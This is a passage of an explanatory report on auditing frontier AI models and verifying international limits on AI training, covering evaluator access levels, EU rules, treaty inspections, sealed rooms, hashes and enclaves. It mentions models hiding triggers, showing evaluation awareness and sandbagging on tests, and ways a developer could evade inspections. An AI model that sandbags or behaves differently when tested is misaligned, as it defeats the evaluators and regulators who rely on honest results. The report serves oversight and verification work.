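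AL1 is a fairly generous form of black-box access. Evaluators can query versions from different stages of training, see the model's written reasoning, use a version that has not been trained to refuse, and turn the filters on and off. They learn which dangerous topics the training data covered, and the developer makes basic statements about its own test results. Evaluators have at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues consider this the minimum under the code, suited to small updates or models that pose little risk.

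At AL2, evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data, see output probabilities and read the scores that safety filters assign. The developer describes its internal tests in detail. This level is for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide it now. It carries some risk because an evaluator can use output probabilities to infer parts of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers.

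AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports, and it gives auditors more than 20 working days. It would suit a model whose release depended on the audit's result.

The main benefit of this scheme is that people can disagree about an audit without misunderstanding each other. It also shows how far practice was from the proposed minimum, since the time evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not meet even AL1.

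The three parts of the scheme can't replace each other. A hidden trigger may be very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator has the whole training set, and an evaluator with only five days can make little use of a large set of internal reports. No single level would describe METR's investigation of OpenAI, in which METR had extensive records but no access to the main model, so auditors would do better to report the three parts separately.

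### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a similarly named scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which rates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels cover the whole company, including its computers, security and decision-making, not just one model.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could catch | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
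|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries, the model's reasoning, some documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, incident records and wider interviews, over months | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
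| AAL-3 | Every model's weights, the training data and internal messages about safety, over several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

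The cost estimates are very uncertain. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 it judged that AAL-4 was infeasible but might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began quickly.

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors trust the company. At AAL-1 they mostly accept what it tells them. At AAL-2 they check samples but assume that the rest is similar and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-4 they assume that a rich and determined company will take every chance to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows this standard from arms control and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

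To meet AAL-4, auditors would arrive at short notice, interview staff and take some chips apart to look for tampering, which would destroy those chips. They would offer rewards to employees who reveal undeclared computing power. A separate team would attack the verification system to see whether it could be fooled.

The company would also face several audit teams that share no tools or other dependencies. Suppose a deception has a 20% chance of fooling any one team. If three teams work independently, the chance that it fools all of them is 0.8%, but if all three rely on the same falsified log, the chance is still 20%.

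AAL-4 is the right standard for a rival government but probably excessive for most domestic audits. It could also make a company feel as exposed as the states in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reject inspections that would reveal too much. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting secrets by using isolated test environments and letting different auditors see different parts of the company. It is unclear how well this would work against a determined government.

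### Giving outsiders what employees get

In May 2026, Apollo Research, writing with AVERI, proposed the simpler rule that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative is as good. For example, because Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in its own tests of Mythos Preview, it would have to give outside testers a way to do the same, though not necessarily the weights.

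This approach is attractive because regulators wouldn't have to keep updating a list of techniques. It also puts the burden of justification on the party that knows most about the model. Apollo Research is not neutral, since it would be one of the evaluators gaining more access, but its experiment with o3 is decent evidence that such access can be useful.

If parity is the only rule, however, a developer that doesn't look inside its models owes outsiders no way to look inside them, so a careless company would have lighter obligations than a careful one. Apollo Research avoids this by also recommending minimum access that includes the model's full reasoning, its activations and the ability to retrain it. The EU regulation goes further than parity because it gives employees' access as an example of what the Commission can demand, not as the upper limit.

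### The risk from auditors themselves

Developers worry that an evaluator will leak something or that a hacker will steal an evaluator's password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as model theft, tampering and accidental leaks. The paper, written for the British defence research institute RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

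Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access and queries as among the least risky. But they rate even queries as a high risk for helping people find ways around a model's safeguards. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an audit make every other risk worse. The researchers therefore recommend passwords that expire automatically, access limited to the task, and security checks on evaluators before they start.

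The ratings are expert judgements supported by few real cases. To illustrate access that outlasts its purpose, the paper cites a contractor to Anthropic that left open a folder about websites used in training. This was a security lapse, but the contractor wasn't auditing the model, and nobody is known to have exploited the folder. Developers' fear of auditors is reasonable, but the harm they fear is still mostly hypothetical.

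Changing a model's internals is also less risky than it sounds. Auditors would not want to give up retraining, since it exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game. If an auditor retrains a copy on an isolated machine and deletes it afterwards, tampering can't affect the version that customers use. The remaining danger is that somebody steals the copy, which is why there is interest in secure enclaves.

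Hurel and colleagues also recommend that developers log and review evaluators' sessions to catch theft, while the European Commission can order developers to stop logging the Commission's own sessions. The two don't formally conflict, because the RUSI framework does not cover regulators, but they are in tension, because a log that would reveal theft would also reveal the test questions to the developer. One compromise would be for an independent body to keep the log sealed and open it only if there were evidence of a leak.

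### How the rules compare with treaties

The table compares the main rules and proposals with three treaty inspections. "Refusal" means what the inspected party can do to keep inspectors out, or what happens if it tries.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Notice | Scope | Refusal | Protection of secrets | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice visit | A yearly quota | 16 hours | Listed sites | None at listed sites | Only items big enough to matter | The other country |
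| IAEA Additional Protocol | Routine checks or inconsistent information | 24 hours, or 2 during a visit | Nuclear sites, sometimes other places | None at nuclear sites; elsewhere the state must offer other proof | Managed access | International agency |
| CWC challenge inspection | Another member's accusation | 12 hours | Anywhere | None, unless the council stops it | Shrouding and restricted sampling | International agency |
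| EU Article 92 | Insufficient information or suspected systemic risk | Deadline set in each decision | Model, weights, code and hosting infrastructure | Fines | Confidentiality duties | AI Office or its experts |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment of a model | By agreement | "Appropriate" access | Developers need not sign | Mostly contracts | Outside evaluators |
| California and New York laws | New models and serious incidents | None | Developers' own reports | No inspection to refuse | Redactions | Nobody |
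| Apollo Research's proposal | The developer's own testing | Not specified | What in-house testers used | Developer must justify it | Isolated test environments | Outside evaluators |
| AAL-4 proposal | Continuous | Short or none | Models, data, hardware and staff | Depends on the law or contract | Isolated environments, divided teams | Several independent teams |

The CWC fixes the hour by which an accused state must let inspectors in, whereas under the EU regulation the Commission chooses a deadline and may extend it if the developer gives good reasons. That flexibility is sensible for a complicated technical request, but it gives a dishonest developer more time to prepare.

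Unlike the CWC, the EU regulation also does not require those who withhold access to offer other proof, or inspectors to report how much access they received. The EU could adopt both rules fairly easily. Apollo Research has proposed a rule similar to the first, under which a developer that withheld a form of access would have to show that an alternative worked as well.

Treaties also tend to be reciprocal, at least on paper. The Commission can demand the weights of an American model, but the US government has no matching right over European models. European developers such as Mistral AI face the same rules as American ones, which makes the arrangement fairer than it looks, but most leading developers are American or Chinese, so most of the burden falls on foreign companies. West Germany and Japan objected to nuclear inspections on similar grounds in the 1960s.

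AI regulators have some advantages over weapons inspectors. If a developer refuses access, the European Commission can fine it. In an urgent case, the Commission can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The IAEA could do nothing comparable to North Korea. The Commission can also work without the developer recording what it does, whereas inspectors at a missile base had escorts. And because a model can be copied, an evaluator can retrain or even ruin a copy while the developer keeps its product, but no state would let a foreign inspector take a warhead apart.

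These advantages disappear if a developer does not need the European market. The Commission can require access as a condition of selling a model, but that gives it little leverage over a model that a foreign company keeps for its own research. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

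## Technical designs for inspecting data centres without exposing secrets

The European Commission can demand a model's weights because developers want to sell in Europe. The United States and China have no such leverage over each other, and each would expect the other's inspectors to steal whatever they saw. Engineers have therefore tried to build devices that let inspectors check a specific fact without learning anything else. Nuclear laboratories began this work in the 1990s, and AI researchers have borrowed much of it. Nearly all of the work has not gone beyond designs and laboratory tests, so it helps show what governments could check but is poor evidence of whether they would agree to inspections.

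### A green light for plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads. Shea (2001), writing from inside the IAEA, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data. Waiting for the countries to process the parts into a form with no secrets left might have taken decades.

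They chose an information barrier. The instrument measures the neutrons and gamma rays coming out of a closed container, compares each result with an agreed reference value that isn't secret, and shows the inspector only whether the result is higher or lower. If the agreed value is 2 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector sees the same green light whether the container holds 2.1 kilograms or 5. A watchdog circuit shuts the instrument down if anyone opens the casing.

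A green light doesn't show that the plutonium came from a warhead, because a lump of the same metal from a storeroom would also pass. That was acceptable for the initiative, which aimed to keep surplus material from going back into weapons, but it would not be enough for counting dismantled warheads.

Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, years after the initiative ended. Shea later wrote that new administrations in both countries had decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

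### Trusting a box that the other side built

The host needs assurance that the device can't leak secrets, while the inspector has to know that its green light is genuine. Under the trilateral scheme, the host country would manufacture each instrument and certify that it was safe from espionage. Inspectors would therefore rely on equipment built by the country they were inspecting, and they couldn't take it apart after a measurement because it might still contain the secret reading. Shea called this the IAEA's most challenging task.

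Inspectors can test the device on reference samples, some of which should pass and some of which should fail. They can also ask the host for spares to take apart. If the host builds ten supposedly identical devices but rigs one, inspectors who pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart have a 10% chance of using the rigged device and a 90% chance of taking it apart.

This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged device. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on data centres, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. The draft concludes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to produce electronics that two rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with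 extremely simple chips.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a battery-powered box that the two countries designed together from ordinary commercial parts. It checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds a threshold. The partners tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014. The box works in a laboratory, but the partners were still working out how to interpret a green light when inspectors don't already know what is in the container.

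In practice inspections of warhead dismantlement, people caused as much trouble as electronics. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool the detector. In an American–British exercise at about the same time, the inspecting side had not expected to have to justify its checks on the equipment, which led to friction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

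### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that does not require measuring anything secret. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the host fires neutrons through a warhead at three detectors, each of which keeps a running count. The host knows that a genuine warhead will let 300, 450 and 620 neutrons reach them. Those numbers are secret because they reveal the warhead's structure, so the host loads the detectors with 700, 550 and 380 counts before the test. Afterwards all three read 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted without seeing the warhead. A decoy that let 500 neutrons reach the first detector would push its count to 1,200.

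Neutron counts fluctuate, so the host also has to vary the starting counts at random. Otherwise the scatter in the results would reveal how many neutrons came through the warhead.

A dishonest host could load the first detector with 500 counts to suit the decoy. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a second warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one chosen from a missile on duty. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set goes with which warhead. A set that suits only the decoy has a 50% chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead and giving a wrong total. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about one in 1,000.

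The detectors can be purely physical, with no electronics to tamper with. A team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of small metal cubes, but nobody has used it to verify a warhead under a treaty.

One reason is that no treaty has required it. New START counted warheads on missiles, and covers were enough for that. Governments would need one of these devices to verify limits on warheads in storage, and they have never agreed to such limits.

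### What shows from outside a data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres by what they require of the suspected country. Some need little or no access, some need its permission, and some need rules about the hardware.

An analyst can track a large data centre from the start of construction without permission. Satellite images show the construction, infrared images show waste heat, and new substations and power lines indicate demand for electricity. A site that draws 140 megawatts can power about 100,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. Sales records and shipments of specialised equipment provide a second estimate.

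Even a well-hidden site leaves some traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a country building a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do it, and someone there might reveal the project.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread a training run over many small sites. But inspectors would have to trace millions of chips already in use.

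None of this shows which model is running, on what data, or for what purpose. Power readings from inside the building may help distinguish training from use, but a determined operator could probably disguise the pattern.

Changing the hardware could make it easier to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. If the limit were one gigabit per second, text moving at 100,000 tokens a second would use well under 1% of it. But chips that train a model jointly must keep exchanging updates, and for a model with a trillion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter would take more than four hours. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but wouldn't need to see the developer's code. The method would weaken if developers learned to train with fewer exchanges, which some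 are trying to do.

### Checking one training run

Suppose two countries agree to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and one of them declares a 75-day run on 20,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the run uses

20,000 × 75 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^25

operations, about half the limit. Nobody has carried out a complete check of such a claim, but the published designs fit together roughly as follows.

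Inspectors first visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately, because it requires permission but no new technology.

During the training run, the developer saves a copy of the model every hour and sends the inspectors a *hash* of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The developer also sends hashes of the code and training data. The inspectors learn nothing about the model from these hashes, but if the developer later shows them altered files, the hashes won't match.

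The inspectors also want a record that the developer doesn't write. *A system overview* proposes network taps, simple devices on the data centre's cables that hash the traffic passing through. The developer calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the taps send out only these hashes. The draft follows a single request to a finished model through this system. Monitoring a training run would be harder, because the chips exchange far more data.

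After the run, the inspectors choose 50 of its 1,800 hours at random. For each hour, the developer takes the saved model, code and data into a sealed room whose only outside connection is a controlled link for the inspectors' requests and the result of the check. Computers there check that the files match the hashes, repeat the hour's training, and compare the resulting model with the next saved copy.

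If the developer lied about 10% of the hours, this sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it lied about 1%, the chance is about 40%. With 200 chips in the sealed room, repeating one hour of work by 20,000 chips takes 100 hours, so checking the whole sample would take about seven months. Checking 50 five-minute segments instead would take 17 days, with the same chances of catching a lie, but the developer would have to save the model 12 times as often.

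Even an honest developer's result may not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. To repeat a calculation exactly, the sealed room therefore needs a record of the type of chip, the software version and how the developer divided up the work.

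Each side brings its own computers to the sealed room, and the draft recommends adding a third set from another party. A result leaves the room only if all three sets agree. If everything matches, the inspectors receive a "yes", while the model and data stay in the building. A file that is missing or doesn't match its hash counts as a failure. If the repeated training gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate.

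The inspectors still have to check whether the chips did anything else. Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours, of which the declared run used 36 million. The developer has to account for the rest, and inspectors can use power meters to check whether the total is plausible. If the meters are accurate to within 5%, about 2 million chip-hours could go unnoticed. That is enough for 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

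### Where each plan needs people

The main proposals disagree about how much of this work machines can do.

| Proposal | Main idea | People on site |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Six largely independent layers of evidence | To install and inspect devices and interview staff; not for intelligence work |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical access until better technology is ready | From the start, to count chips and install cameras |
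| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Remote monitoring, with inspection as a backstop | After anomalies or requests, and routinely at the largest facilities |
| Harack and colleagues | Hashes checked in a neutral data centre | To inspect hardware and to build and secure the neutral site |
| Shih and colleagues | Oversight, proof and infrastructure | Probably most for oversight and least for proof |

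*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Any one of them, fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are close to ready, but the three technical layers will probably be possible to evade until engineers solve a long list of problems.

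The same report breaks verification into four jobs: confirming that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A sensible cheat will choose the area where detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation in three of these areas and a 40% chance in the fourth, the cheat has a 40% chance of being caught.

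Employees can cover several of these weak points at once. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any of them might have noticed a secret training run. This protection will shrink as AI does more of the work. Employees also need a safe way to disclose violations, and the report suggests regular in-person meetings with inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and whatever data companies volunteer. This should work fairly well for finding a new data centre, but much less well for detecting when a declared one switches from serving customers to forbidden training. An automatic trigger can respond only to what the sensors detect, so routine visits to the largest sites would matter more than the word "backstop" suggests.

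They also identify a staffing problem. International weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would train people whom the companies it inspects want to hire.

Harack and colleagues propose that rival governments build and guard a data centre together. Developers would send their files there for checking, and neither government could read them. *A system overview* instead proposes a sealed room in every monitored data centre, so that secret files never leave, even in encrypted form. A shared site means fewer rooms to guard, but each developer must send its most valuable files to a place that a rival helped build. I expect governments would accept the local rooms more readily, although the rooms would need many more guards.

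*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, and treats the three as complementary. Oversight presumably needs the most people, while a mathematical proof can be sent as a file. Infrastructure needs people to install it and check for tampering. The paper's main contribution may be that researchers from both countries worked on it. Inspectors from each country would have to trust the verification tools, which is easier if both countries helped develop them.

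*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Chip counts and cameras would be a reasonable start.

### Testing weights that stay in the building

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs an approved program on encrypted data, can let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. The developer and the auditor both read the program beforehand. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and signs the result without revealing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

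The program can use white-box methods, such as suppressing a model's evaluation awareness or retraining a copy, and report only how much the results change. A structured interface gives auditors a fixed set of such operations and excludes any that would let them copy the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The trial is useful evidence that a government and a developer can make the arrangement work, but weaker evidence about its security, because both wanted it to succeed.

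Enclaves have a poor record against attackers. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in enclaves and related security hardware made by itself and its competitor AMD. Software updates can't repair some hardware flaws, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Enclaves may be secure enough for a British audit of an American company well before they are secure enough for inspections between the United States and China.

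Separate devices are cheaper to replace than AI chips. *A system overview* sets a target of keeping a verification system's cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. For 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $60 million and $6 million. Nobody has yet built the whole system, so its actual cost is unknown.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. The developer would run a calculation on its own computers and prove that it had done so correctly. In one demonstration, proving that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 1,000 random checks would take a little over nine days. But these proofs use whole numbers, and no one has yet worked out how to reproduce the rounding of real AI chips in them.

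Several companies are now testing equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These are the companies' own accounts of their work, but it is a good sign that an outside team controls Lucid's tests.

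| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Information barrier for plutonium | Tested on real plutonium, never adopted |
| Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads | Tested on metal cubes |
| Cameras and equipment counts | Used at nuclear sites, proposed for AI treaties |
| Network taps | Used by stock exchanges and telecoms companies, in development for AI treaties |
| Repeating a sample of AI work | Pilot under way |
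| Secure enclaves for AI tests | Tried by a government and a developer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of AI work | Demonstrated on fairly small models |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Proposed |

### False alarms, repeated questions and outdated limits

A mismatch in the sealed room could mean cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray that changed one digit. *A system overview* describes a system expected to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest check in a million fails, inspectors will face several false alarms every day. Treating every alarm as a violation will make the agreement collapse, but accepting every excuse will make cheating safe. The two sides would need to measure the normal error rate before the agreement started, and agree on what access inspectors get when the rate rises.

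Yes-or-no answers can also leak secrets if inspectors ask enough questions. Suppose a developer wants to hide how much computing it used, but inspectors can choose a new threshold for each question. They ask whether the figure is above the middle of the possible range, then above the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten answers narrow the range about a thousandfold, and 20 about a millionfold. The remedy is to fix the questions and limit their number in advance, which is part of what Daley means by filterability.

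Copying a whole model through yes-or-no answers would be impractical. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits, and each answer reveals at most one. Repeated questions could mainly expose small, valuable facts, such as a model's size or the proportions of its training data. A device rigged to fail at chosen times could also leak one bit per failure, so the parties would need to limit failures as well as questions.

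The hardest objection is that the limit this equipment would check, 10^26 operations, is only a rough proxy for danger and gets worse as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that once needed eight times the limit. A cheat could also do more each year with the 3 × 10^24 operations that the power meters failed to detect.

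Developers can also make a finished model more capable by training it further or running it for longer on each answer. The Institute for Progress notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A limit on the largest training runs would miss much of that research, which can consist of many smaller experiments.

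*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no fixed limit can hold back a capability for ever, and treats verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences. Governments could lower the limit over time, but would then have to inspect smaller data centres and more ordinary businesses. They could also replace the limit with a rule about what models can do and run the tests in the sealed room. Inspectors could then be confident they had tested the right model, but would still have to work out whether it was sandbagging.
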